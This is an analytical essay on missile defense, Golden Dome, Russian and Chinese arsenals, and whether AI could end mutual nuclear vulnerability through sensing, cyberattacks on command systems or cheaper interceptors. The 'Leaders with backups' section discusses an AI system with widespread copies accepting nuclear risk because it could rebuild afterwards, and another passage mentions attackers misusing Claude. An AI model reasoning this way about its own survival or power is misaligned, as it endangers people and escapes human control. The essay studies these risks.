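In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which barred each from defending its whole territory. The treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site down within months of completing it.

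The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is some of the best evidence for Jervis's theory, because two hostile governments agreed to leave their people exposed to nuclear attack and the agreement lasted thirty years. But neither side gave up a defense that worked. Both also kept improving the weapons that could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, so the treaty blocked only one of the two ways to escape mutual vulnerability.

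Ronald Reagan objected to mutual vulnerability on moral grounds. In a March 1983 speech he asked whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them, and he began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). According to the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), he envisioned several layers of interceptors, including lasers and other directed-energy weapons, that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." Reagan admitted in the same speech that a state with both defenses and offensive weapons could look like an aggressor. In 1985 his adviser Paul Nitze said a defense should be deployed only if it could survive an attack and if adding to it cost less than adding the missiles needed to defeat it.

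SDI never met Nitze's conditions, but it still affected relations with the Soviet Union. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed eliminating all their ballistic missiles. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining SDI to the laboratory and Reagan refused. Soviet leaders worried about what the program might become, which fits Glaser's argument about the distant future.

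Brilliant Pebbles, which scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed in the late 1980s, was the version of SDI closest to today's plans. It called for thousands of small interceptors in low orbit, each able to find and hit a missile by itself. President George H. W. Bush reduced the number to about a thousand in 1991, when the aim became stopping small attacks. The Clinton administration ended the program in 1993.

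In 2002 the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, mainly to defend itself against countries such as North Korea, and the defense it built remained small. In 2016 Congress removed the word "limited" from its description of the attacks that the defense should stop. But as late as 2022, according to the Atlantic Council's *First We Will Defend the Homeland* (2025), official policy was to stay ahead of North Korea's missiles and to rely on deterrence against Russia and China. The paper argues that this policy no longer meets American needs, partly because North Korea's growing arsenal will require more interceptors, which Russia and China may see as a threat to their own forces.

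### Golden Dome in late 2026

On January 27, 2025, President Trump ordered a defense of the whole country against missiles of every kind from any enemy. The project, now called Golden Dome, is supposed to combine sensors in space, an automated command system, and interceptors on land, at sea and in orbit.

Trump initially said Golden Dome would cost $175 billion, and Guetlein now estimates about $185 billion through 2035. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with about 60% going to the interceptors in orbit. The orbiting layer would therefore cost roughly $72 billion for each missile it could engage at once, and Russia and China each have hundreds of missiles that can reach the United States. The administration had not published a design, so the CBO had to assume one. Defense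 Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* reports Guetlein's objection that the estimate did not reflect "what we're building."

He may well be right, because the part he is building first looks much smaller. In September 2026 he said that the first stage, due by 2028, would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland." A decapitation attack tries to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off, before they can order retaliation. Defense Daily suggested that the first stage might be the existing interceptors in Alaska plus shorter-range defenses for Washington and the command that controls American nuclear forces. The full system is due by 2035 and, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*, depends on directed-energy weapons and sensors that are not ready yet.

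The evidence from testing is still thin. The first large-scale tests mainly checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). The Space Force plans to demonstrate an orbiting interceptor in 2028 and has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to develop the technology. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* says that by the end of November 2026, officials had eliminated several firms from parts of that competition for poor performance. SpaceX was cut from the software portion but could still compete to build the hardware.

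Even some small attacks would overwhelm the system that the CBO priced. War on the Rocks notes that a single Russian submarine, acting without orders, could launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads.

### Why a thin shield matters after a first strike

Suppose the United States has a defense that can stop 20 warheads, and China has 300 that can reach American cities. If China attacks first with all 300, 280 arrive and the defense makes almost no difference. If the United States strikes first and destroys 90% of the Chinese force, China has 30 warheads left and 10 arrive. If the strike destroys 95%, China has 15 left and none arrive.

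The surviving missiles might also be easier to intercept. A salvo defeats orbiting interceptors because all the missiles rise within a few minutes. After a first strike, damaged communications could make the survivors launch at different times, which strategists call "ragged retaliation." Other interceptors could then replace those that had fired, which takes only about 200 seconds. Decoys would work as well as before, so the example favors the defense. But a Chinese planner who has to guarantee retaliation cannot assume that decoys will work.

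A partial defense is therefore most useful to a state that strikes first. Even if the state built it only to stop North Korea, other states can't be sure how it would use the same interceptors in a crisis with China.

The first stage of Golden Dome is harder to judge by this standard. Protecting the president and the nuclear command system from a surprise attack makes American retaliation more certain and gives officials less reason to launch on warning. This protection resembles the defenses around missile silos that some Cold War arms controllers favored. But the same interceptors would protect American leaders from retaliation if the United States had attacked first, and some would also protect the people of Washington.

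### What Russia and China built

In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons as a response to American missile defenses. They included a large missile with room for many warheads and decoys, and glide vehicles that maneuver on the way to their targets. Two others, Poseidon and Burevestnik, do not travel through space. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean and explode off a coastal city. Burevestnik is a cruise missile whose nuclear engine would let it take a very long route around defenses. Putin announced successful tests of both in October 2025.

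Russia had about 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, so it did not need either weapon to get past 44 interceptors. The American Physical Society's explanation is that a weapon takes a decade or more to develop and should then work for at least another decade. Planners therefore prepare for the defenses an enemy might have in twenty years, and they tend to assume the worst. This fits Jervis's theory reasonably well, but Putin's explanation also suits him politically, and prestige or pressure from designers may have influenced Russia's decision to build the weapons.

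China's buildup, which may be a response to missile defense, is much larger. For decades China kept an arsenal in the low hundreds of warheads. The Pentagon expects it to grow from about 600 in 2025 to more than 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 researchers found that China was building hundreds of new missile silos, and it reportedly tested a glide vehicle that traveled partway around the world in orbit.

One explanation for China's nuclear buildup is that China fears losing its ability to retaliate. The Pentagon has reported that the Chinese military justifies multiple warheads, decoys and glide vehicles as necessary to defeat missile defenses. Others think China wants to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan by making any American nuclear threat too dangerous to carry out. Chinese leaders may also believe that a great power should have a large arsenal and expect one to win them more respect.

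Missile defense cannot be the only cause, because the number of American interceptors was not growing when China began building the silos. Silos are also an odd choice for a government worried about accurate American warheads, unless it plans to launch on warning or leave many of them empty. But the first two explanations are difficult to separate. An arsenal that can survive an American first strike is also what China would want before risking a war over Taiwan, so the United States cannot infer China's intentions from the size of China's arsenal.

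The growth of a third large arsenal also complicates the relationship between the other two. Three nuclear-armed states cannot each have as many warheads as their two rivals combined, but all three can have enough to destroy their rivals' cities after being attacked.

Lieber and Press (2023), in *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, blame much of the danger of a three-way arms race on an American rule against deliberately targeting civilians. The United States may aim its nuclear weapons only at military sites, so every new Chinese silo adds a target. At two warheads per silo, 350 new silos would require 700 more American warheads, and Russia might feel it had to respond. Lieber and Press propose threatening to strike Chinese or Russian cities if American cities are attacked. If this threat required 100 warheads, they think a total force of 1,000 might be enough.

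The best-known critics of the theory of the nuclear revolution deny that the present rule spares civilians, since many military targets are in or near cities and strikes on hardened sites would spread fallout. They also want to keep counterforce weapons for use against countries such as North Korea, but their advice for dealing with great powers is close to Jervis's.

### Should Washington say so to Beijing?

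Milne interviewed American and Chinese experts and former officials. Both sides appeared to think that their countries were currently vulnerable to each other, but they were unsure that this would last. The United States had committed itself to "strategic stability" with China without officially deciding whether to accept vulnerability. Her calculations in 2017 suggested that the United States might still be able to reduce the damage from a war under some conditions. China's arsenal has more than doubled since then.

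Supporters of an official acknowledgment of mutual vulnerability argue that it would concede nothing of substance and might weaken the argument in Beijing for more missiles. Opponents fear that Japan and other allies would doubt that America would risk its own cities for them. They also worry that China would feel safer starting a conventional war, as the stability-instability paradox suggests.

Both camps may exaggerate what a statement could do. Chinese planners would still count American interceptors and warheads that can destroy silos, and a later president could withdraw the statement. The ABM Treaty was more convincing because it limited what each side could build. Trump's order has made a simple statement even harder to believe, because it names no enemy to which the United States is willing to remain vulnerable.

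### Is a shield harmless?

Defenders of Golden Dome present it as a way to protect the American people. An interceptor that destroys a warhead by colliding with it does not harm a country that never launches a missile. It might also stop an accidental launch, which threats of retaliation cannot deter. Reagan's question still has force, because a government that could save a million people and chose not to would find that choice hard to justify.

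However, Jervis argues that a weapon that protects cities is offensive because it frees its owner from the fear of retaliation. His argument is strongest against a broad defense combined with accurate nuclear weapons. It is weaker against a small system meant to stop accidental launches, especially one too small to intercept what would be left of a rival's arsenal after a first strike. But even an accidental launch can be hard to stop, since a single missile may carry five to ten warheads.

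Brodie saw in 1946 that a success rate that would have been superb against ordinary bombs is not enough against nuclear ones. If a defense has a 95% chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that it stops all of ten is about 60%. The chance that it stops all of a hundred is less than 1%, and on average five get through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all hundred, it would need about a 99.9% chance of stopping each one.

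The American Physical Society points out that a defense against nuclear missiles protects a country decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but that rivals begin to respond as soon as work on it starts. Even if the world would be safer once both sides had excellent defenses, a government would first have to spend years with a shield good enough to frighten its rivals but not good enough to protect its people. If the shield can stop 20 warheads but leads a rival to add 100, an all-out attack would hit the country with 80 more warheads than if it had no shield.

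## Would transformative AI end the secure second strike?

Transformative AI means AI that changes economies and military research about as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly much faster. A country that had it well before its rivals might try to escape retaliation in three ways. It could use better sensors to find and destroy a rival's weapons, more capable cyberattacks to disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), or cheaper interceptors to block the missiles that survived. These advances could all arrive together if AI speeds up military research. Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) examine the three strategies in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* and expect deterrence to survive them all, unless AI improves so fast that other states have no time to respond.

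### Finding and destroying the weapons

AI could help an attacker find nuclear forces by analyzing data that intelligence agencies already have. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy said that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can go through. China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training image-recognition software. If the software can narrow down a launcher's location, the attacker needs fewer warheads to cover the area. To look for submarines, AI could combine sonar, magnetic readings and radar images of the sea surface, each of which may be too weak to reveal one by itself.

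The case against is that hiding can improve too, often cheaply. Crews can hang nets over roads, build decoys or drive faster. In the earlier example, an attacker needed at least 75 warheads to cover everywhere a launcher could have gone at 40 kilometers per hour, but would need about 170 if the launcher moved at 60. No software can recover a submarine's sound once the noise of the sea has drowned it out. By Winter-Levy's figures, a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every one.

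I think the threat to mobile launchers is the more serious of the two, because AI is already good at recognizing vehicles in images. But AI could also cause problems at sea without making a disarming strike possible. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, warned in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if a rival could reliably locate its submarines.

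### Disabling the command system

American NC3 consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy suggested that a cyberattack on these systems might delay the order to retaliate long enough for the attacker to find the remaining submarines and launchers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an online forum, makes the same point about an attack on a country's leaders, which might delay retaliation by a few minutes or hours. States may also be creating more opportunities for cyberattack by replacing old analog equipment with digital systems.

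However, some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. Governments also run several separate networks with different software, and some of their command posts are aircraft. A cyberattack would probably require an intruder to stay inside these networks undetected, and a government that discovered the intruder might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. The attacker could test its software only on a model built from what it knew about the network, which is one of its rival's best-kept secrets.

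Some states have also arranged to retaliate without orders from the capital. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts summarized in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, it would have given local commanders the authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it.

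In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib doubt that even very advanced AI could easily disable a nuclear arsenal. They point out that the weapons use old, fairly simple technology and are not connected to a network, so nobody can hack them directly. They accept that the systems that carry launch orders might be more exposed.

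### AI and cyberattacks

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy called cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, but also the most uncertain. In November 2025, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude model to try to break into organizations' systems and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well advanced AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Success on a test range, or against a company connected to the internet, is not evidence that a model could break into nuclear command networks. Those networks are among the best protected in the world, and an AI system would know little about how they are built. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses before an intruder finds them.

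In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large AI lead could make a disarming strike realistic, but even he considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright. He is more worried that an attacker could use weaknesses found by AI to delay a warning or make officials doubt it. He cites Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence that AI can find such weaknesses.

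### Blocking the retaliation

AI could help missile defense most by telling warheads from decoys. In the earlier example, ten warheads traveled with 90 balloons, and 44 interceptors would stop only four or five warheads on average. If software could identify every warhead, the defender could fire four interceptors at each one. AI might also predict a missile's path more accurately and help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors.

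But the software would need reliable examples of enemy decoys to learn from, and rivals have good reason to hide them. Rivals could also stage misleading missile tests when they expect to be watched. If an attacker puts its warheads inside balloons that look exactly like the empty ones, there may be no difference for the software to find. Even with perfect identification, a defender with 44 interceptors could not stop all of a hundred warheads. A rival could also avoid the defenses altogether, for example with a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into the country in advance.

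### No rehearsal

A disarming strike has to succeed on the first attempt against submarines, launchers and silos at nearly the same time, and a government cannot carry one out as a test. With no other evidence, it would need about 300 successful trials in a row to be 95% confident that an operation fails less than 1% of the time.

An attacker could test some parts of a disarming strike in peacetime. Its navy might follow a rival's submarines for years and check its tracking whenever one returned to port. But the attacker could not find out how the crews would behave once they knew a war had begun, or whether its cyberattacks, missiles and interceptors would all work in the same half hour. The defender may also be saving some countermeasures for a real war, so good results in peacetime could make the attacker overconfident.

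A leader would still have to decide whether to act on the system's answer. Lalwani asked her interviewer to imagine telling the president that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. The president might doubt it, or might believe it and still refuse to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a prediction. Winter-Levy argues that moral and political restraints were part of why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when no other country had the bomb.

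I think this safeguard is less dependable than the technical limits. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a machine over their own judgment. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that trust in a new technology often starts too high and may later fall too low. A leader in a crisis might therefore be most willing to believe such a system when it is new and still unreliable.

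### AI as a tool for deception

In 1996 the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moved on the surface of the earth. That period is now over, and experts still disagree about whether anyone can reliably track a mobile launcher. RAND researcher Edward Geist believes that such predictions keep failing for reasons that better computers will not remove. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains two of these reasons.

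One reason is that data can be wrong, and an enemy may have planted it. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing, and more reports that are just as doubtful may not provide one.

The other reason is computational complexity, or how quickly a problem becomes harder as it grows. Suppose an attacker has spotted 30 vehicles, each of which could be a launcher or a decoy. There are about a billion ways to sort them. With 60 vehicles there are about a billion billion, so the number of possibilities can grow much faster than computing power. A good program would not check them all, but Geist argues that in the worst cases it could still take too long to form a complete picture of the battlefield.

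Lin, who admires the book, points out that the worst cases might be rare in practice and that approximate answers are often much easier to compute. This objection weakens the argument as it applies to ordinary battles, but less so for a disarming strike, because an approximate answer may miss a submarine and the defender will be trying to create the worst case.

Geist's more persuasive claim, in my view, is that AI may help the hider more than the seeker. A state knows its own launchers and submarines better than any enemy does. It can simulate attacks on them, try out many decoys and routes, and keep whatever works best. The attacker has to plan without knowing what the defender has chosen. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already argued that technologies of misdirection were winning. They imagined "fog of war machines," programs that plan deceptions automatically.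 They suggested, for example, mixing fake signals into a military's real radio traffic so that enemy software has fewer genuine examples to learn from.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) presents a RAND report that similarly advises the US military to use AI for deception, among other things. But Geist co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support for his view.

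Deception is also dangerous because a state that becomes good at faking launchers may make it harder for its rival to be sure that an apparent attack is false. The 2019 essay opens with the film *WarGames*, in which a computer shows a false Soviet attack on American warning screens.

### When research outruns adaptation

Most of these limits depend on a threatened state having time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* imagines that the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. The United States would have been tempted to strike before the Soviet Union caught up, and the Soviet Union would have had a reason to attack first. In reality, such weapons arrived slowly enough for each side to protect its forces.

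In a more recent example, the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) supposes that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond what the submarine's designers expected at the end of its life.

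This is a hypothetical example, not a forecast. It leaves open how much a century of research would find, since some of a submarine's sound may be impossible to recover at any level of skill. The same research could make submarines quieter, but a submarine already at sea is hard to redesign, whereas a navy can install new software in its sensors within months.

Winter-Levy asks whether AI would give one state an advantage faster than other states adapt. He adds that some advances would be much easier to notice than others. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites or a sea full of sensors, but they might not see that an intelligence agency had found a much better way to analyze images it was already collecting.

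A simple inequality captures the comparison. Let B be the time an attacker needs to build a new capability, N the time before its rival notices, and R the time the rival then needs to respond. The rival is exposed for a while if

B < N + R

The table uses invented numbers of months.

| | B | N | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New software for existing sensors** | 6 | 18 | 12 | The rival is exposed for 24 months |
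| **Thousands of interceptors in orbit** | 48 | 6 | 24 | The rival is ready 18 months early |

A cautious rival may start to respond before it notices anything, as Russia appears to have done with its new torpedo and cruise missile. But if the rival has little AI of its own, R may stay long while the attacker's B gets shorter. The attacker might also defeat the first response before the rival can prepare another.

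### From cheaper designs to working weapons

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most specific argument that AI could reverse the cost advantage of retaliation. He thinks the obstacles to a disarming strike have mostly been financial, and that AI-assisted research could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. In his example, a defender can't afford to keep up when a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, but could if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000.

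That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. With the tenfold reduction that Pimpale predicts, an interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile. For interceptors in orbit, the earlier estimate showed that even a tenfold reduction would leave the cost ratio at about 50 to 1 against the defender.

Pimpale bases his forecast partly on the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48% of their spending, and administration, sales and other overhead make up another 21 to 22%. Most of this pays for desk work. The remaining 31 to 51% goes to producing what they sell, including materials, parts, technicians and some engineers.

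Even if AI made all research and overhead free, the companies' costs would fall only to between a third and a half of today's level. For a tenfold drop, production costs would also have to fall by about 70 to 80%. Pimpale argues that parts could become much cheaper because their prices include engineering and testing. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

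That is a good example of how AI might lower the price of a specialized part. But companies still developing new rockets spend an unusually large share of their money on research. Research costs would matter less for a factory making thousands of identical interceptors, because it could spread those costs over many units even without AI.

Physical tests would also slow weapons development. If a weapon takes ten years to develop, and two of those years go to experiments that AI cannot shorten, the project would still take two years even if AI did everything else instantly. Pimpale agrees in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, that experiments would eventually become the bottleneck. The armed forces would then have to learn to use what the laboratories produce. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect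 on the military will depend mostly on this step. He compared armed forces that cannot absorb the technology to a guest at a feast who cannot open his mouth.

Pimpale's best answer is that missile defense would only have to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. His longer version proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. They would cost $2 trillion at the American Physical Society's price of $20 million each, or $200 billion if the price fell tenfold. The Society estimated that stopping one solid-fuel North Korean missile would take 1,600 to 3,600 interceptors, so 100,000 might stop roughly 28 to 62 similar missiles launched together. That is far too few against an intact Russian or Chinese arsenal, but might be enough after a very successful first strike.

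### How long would the lead have to last?

Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to build all this. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If that lead stayed the same, China would have equally capable AI for at least 17 of the 24 months in his fastest case, and for 53 of the 60 months in his slowest. It could use that time to build decoys, missiles and submarines.

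A lead would therefore have to last for years, or grow. Pimpale thinks it might grow, because better AI can help build its successors, and because companies that now lose secrets when researchers change jobs may guard them more closely. He is very uncertain which country would end up ahead. China has more industrial capacity, which would matter more if progress were slow.

The attacker faces a difficult choice between hiding its new weapons and revealing them. If it hides them, its rival has less reason to prepare, but a single spy could expose the plan. Pimpale notes that a hidden capability also has no effect unless it is used in a nuclear war, where there is a risk that some missiles get through. If the attacker reveals its weapons, it might force its rival to give in without a war, but it would also give the rival time to find a way around them.

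A strike may also be most feasible when a government has little reason to launch one. Pimpale considers a surprise attack easiest in peacetime, because most launchers are in garages and most submarines are in port. But a government at peace has the least to lose by waiting. In a serious crisis it might be more afraid to wait, but by then its rival would probably have moved its weapons into hiding.

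### China, Russia and the smaller powers

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that the United States could probably not overcome China's deterrent even if it won the race to advanced AI. China has a smaller arsenal than Russia but a strong AI industry. It could use AI to build more weapons, protect its leaders from manipulation and keep the United States uncertain about whether a first strike would work. That uncertainty would give China time to strengthen its forces, which would create more uncertainty and give it more time.

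Russia, by contrast, has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. According to the essay, Russia's economy and conventional forces will probably become obsolete if American and Chinese factories start to expand automatically. The United States could then outgrow Russia instead of disarming it, much as economic pressure from the arms race contributed to the Soviet collapse. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome because they have fewer weapons and depend more on trade.

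Comparing China with Russia helps separate the number of warheads from the ability to keep them safe. But a country can keep its nuclear weapons even if a rival's economy far outgrows its own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the American economy is already almost 15 times the size of Russia's and nearly 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet Washington still has great difficulty getting either to do what it wants. If the American economy grew by 30% a year for ten years while Russia's grew by 2%, the ratio between them would rise from 15 to about 170, still well below America's current ratio to North Korea.

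The Soviet collapse is also an uncertain guide. The Soviet government fell, but Russia inherited a nuclear force that could still destroy the United States. An economic lead would endanger that force only if the United States used it to build sensors and defenses that Russia could not evade. Until then, greater wealth might give the United States more influence without letting it threaten Russia's survival.

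The essay also considers a slower approach, in which the leading state makes a series of demands, each too small to justify nuclear war, and uses AI to persuade its rival's leaders to accept them. But nobody knows in advance which demand will go too far, because leaders sometimes tolerate a great deal and sometimes react violently to a minor insult. According to the essay, very persuasive AI would probably work well on an unprepared leader, but less well on one whose own AI advisers can check the arguments.

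### What an intact deterrent would still protect

Goldstein and Salib thought that whether nuclear deterrence survived mattered more than who first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people. If deterrence survives, the country that loses the AGI race can still defend its own territory. But it may lose influence everywhere else, because a threat of nuclear war is believable only when the stakes are high enough. For example, American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. A country with much better AI might therefore win one proxy war after another without directly attacking any nuclear-armed rival.

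This is close to the stability-instability paradox, except that one side would be both safer and more tempted than the other. It also suggests that many of Jervis's hopes for a more peaceful world could fail even if the secure second strike survived.

A state that feared losing its deterrent might also protect it in dangerous ways. Goldstein and Salib mention giving more people the authority to launch, or building automatic systems that fire unless someone regularly tells them not to. A desperate state might even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil and ruin the global climate. Missile defenses could not prevent this, because the weapons would not need to be launched. Goldstein and Salib warn that such measures would greatly increase the risk of accidental or unauthorized nuclear war.

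Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect milder versions of the same problem. A state might build more warheads, shorten the steps needed to launch them, or let launcher crews fire without waiting for a radio message that an enemy could intercept. They think the risk would be especially high in countries such as India and Pakistan, which have less money and less experience with nuclear weapons. A state could take these steps because it wrongly believed an AI breakthrough had happened, since it would have no reliable way to check.

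### Leaders with backups

All of these arguments assume that the people who would order an attack fear the losses from retaliation. One reader of the forum essay objected that an AI system might not, because if its copies were spread widely enough, it could lose 99% of its side in a war and rebuild from what was left. The author replied that the same reasoning applies to anyone who cares mainly about the distant future and will take large risks. Someone who cares about people alive today would need a much bigger advantage before attacking.

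Under the earlier formula for risk-taking, a challenger that values a disputed territory at 5 units will accept about a 0.5% risk of a war in which it would lose 1,000 units. If backups reduced that loss to 10 units, it would accept about a 33% risk.

Governments have practical reasons to protect their people, who work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The reply also raised the possibility that, even without an AI system in charge, a ruthless government might be more willing to risk its population if machines did most of the work and fighting and its leaders were safe. The author thought this willingness would probably lead to more reckless bargaining before it led to deliberate nuclear war.

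Copies of an AI system would still need working computers, electricity and eventually chip factories to run, and a rival could aim its missiles at those instead of at cities. Deterrence might then still work against such a leader, but only if the rival knew what the leader feared losing and could still strike it.

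## Can mutual vulnerability be kept, or rebuilt around AI programs?

A government that fears an AI-assisted first strike could try three strategies, each based on a different lesson from the Cold War. It could protect its nuclear forces, threaten to sabotage a rival's AI program before the program succeeds, or make its own AI program so resilient that nobody would gain much by attacking it.

### Protecting the nuclear second strike

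The political scientist James Fearon expects nuclear-armed states to remain vulnerable to each other even after one of them builds AGI. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) lists ways a defender can respond, such as building decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, and finding other ways to deliver a bomb. A state can take these steps without anyone's agreement and without making a rival's weapons less safe.

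The weak point in keeping or rebuilding mutual vulnerability is the time it can take. A launcher crew can have new decoys within months, but a new class of submarine takes decades. A state far behind in AI may also not know which of its protections has stopped working, so it may pay for the wrong ones.

If the stronger side held back, the weaker side would have more time. The stronger side could keep its attack submarines away from its rival's missile submarines, cap its interceptors, and limit the sensors best suited to tracking launchers. The cap on interceptors would be much the easiest to check, because each side can count the other's, as the superpowers did under the ABM Treaty. A navy could hardly prove that it had stopped following submarines without showing where its own were. Limits on sensors would be even harder to check, because what a satellite can find depends partly on software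 that outsiders never see.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, illustrate the problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet do the same for an AI system, and researchers who study the inner workings of these systems cannot produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

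Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognizable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Such an agreement would create the differentiation that Jervis hoped submarines would provide. Companies might join to win government contracts. But a state planning a surprise has a strong incentive to run its military work on unmarked civilian machines.

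### After New START

The last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, according to *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (Outlook India, 2026). The inspections had stopped in 2020.

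Putin offered to keep observing the main limits while the two countries negotiated. Trump refused, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that would include China. As of December 2026, no negotiations had begun with Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." This is close to Jervis's central claim, but their statement contained no steps toward limits on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes, as a possible sign of movement, that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the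 other two make deep cuts first. But Trump says the Chinese still ask whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their buildup.

Smaller steps look more feasible. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China notify each other before missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, but the United States and China don't have one with each other. China did voluntarily give notice of two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026. It could also set up a 24-hour crisis center like the American and Russian ones. On September 11, 2001, the United States used its center to assure Russia that American forces were not preparing to attack it.

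More ambitiously, the United States, Russia and China could all accept New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China would probably stay below it even if it loaded every launcher it has. But a limit on launchers would let each country put more warheads on each missile, which Jervis considered especially dangerous for missiles in silos. The Arms Control Association therefore wants the nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles.

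The United States and China have moved a little faster on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence," and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. On November 20 Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails," but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content or when negotiations would start. Nothing announced so far would restrict the use of AI to find submarines or mobile launchers.

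### Why would the leader agree?

Trump was reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A leader can have a rational reason for such reluctance.

Suppose the leading state thinks that unlimited work on sensors and interceptors has a 10% chance of freeing it from retaliation, and that success would be worth 100 units. Accepting limits that rule out success then means giving up an expected 10 units. Suppose the limits would also cut the chance of a nuclear war by half a percentage point, and that such a war would do 1,000 units of harm to each side. That benefit is worth only 5 units, so the leader refuses. The other state gains the same 5 units and also avoids a 10% chance of being unable to retaliate, so it is eager to sign.

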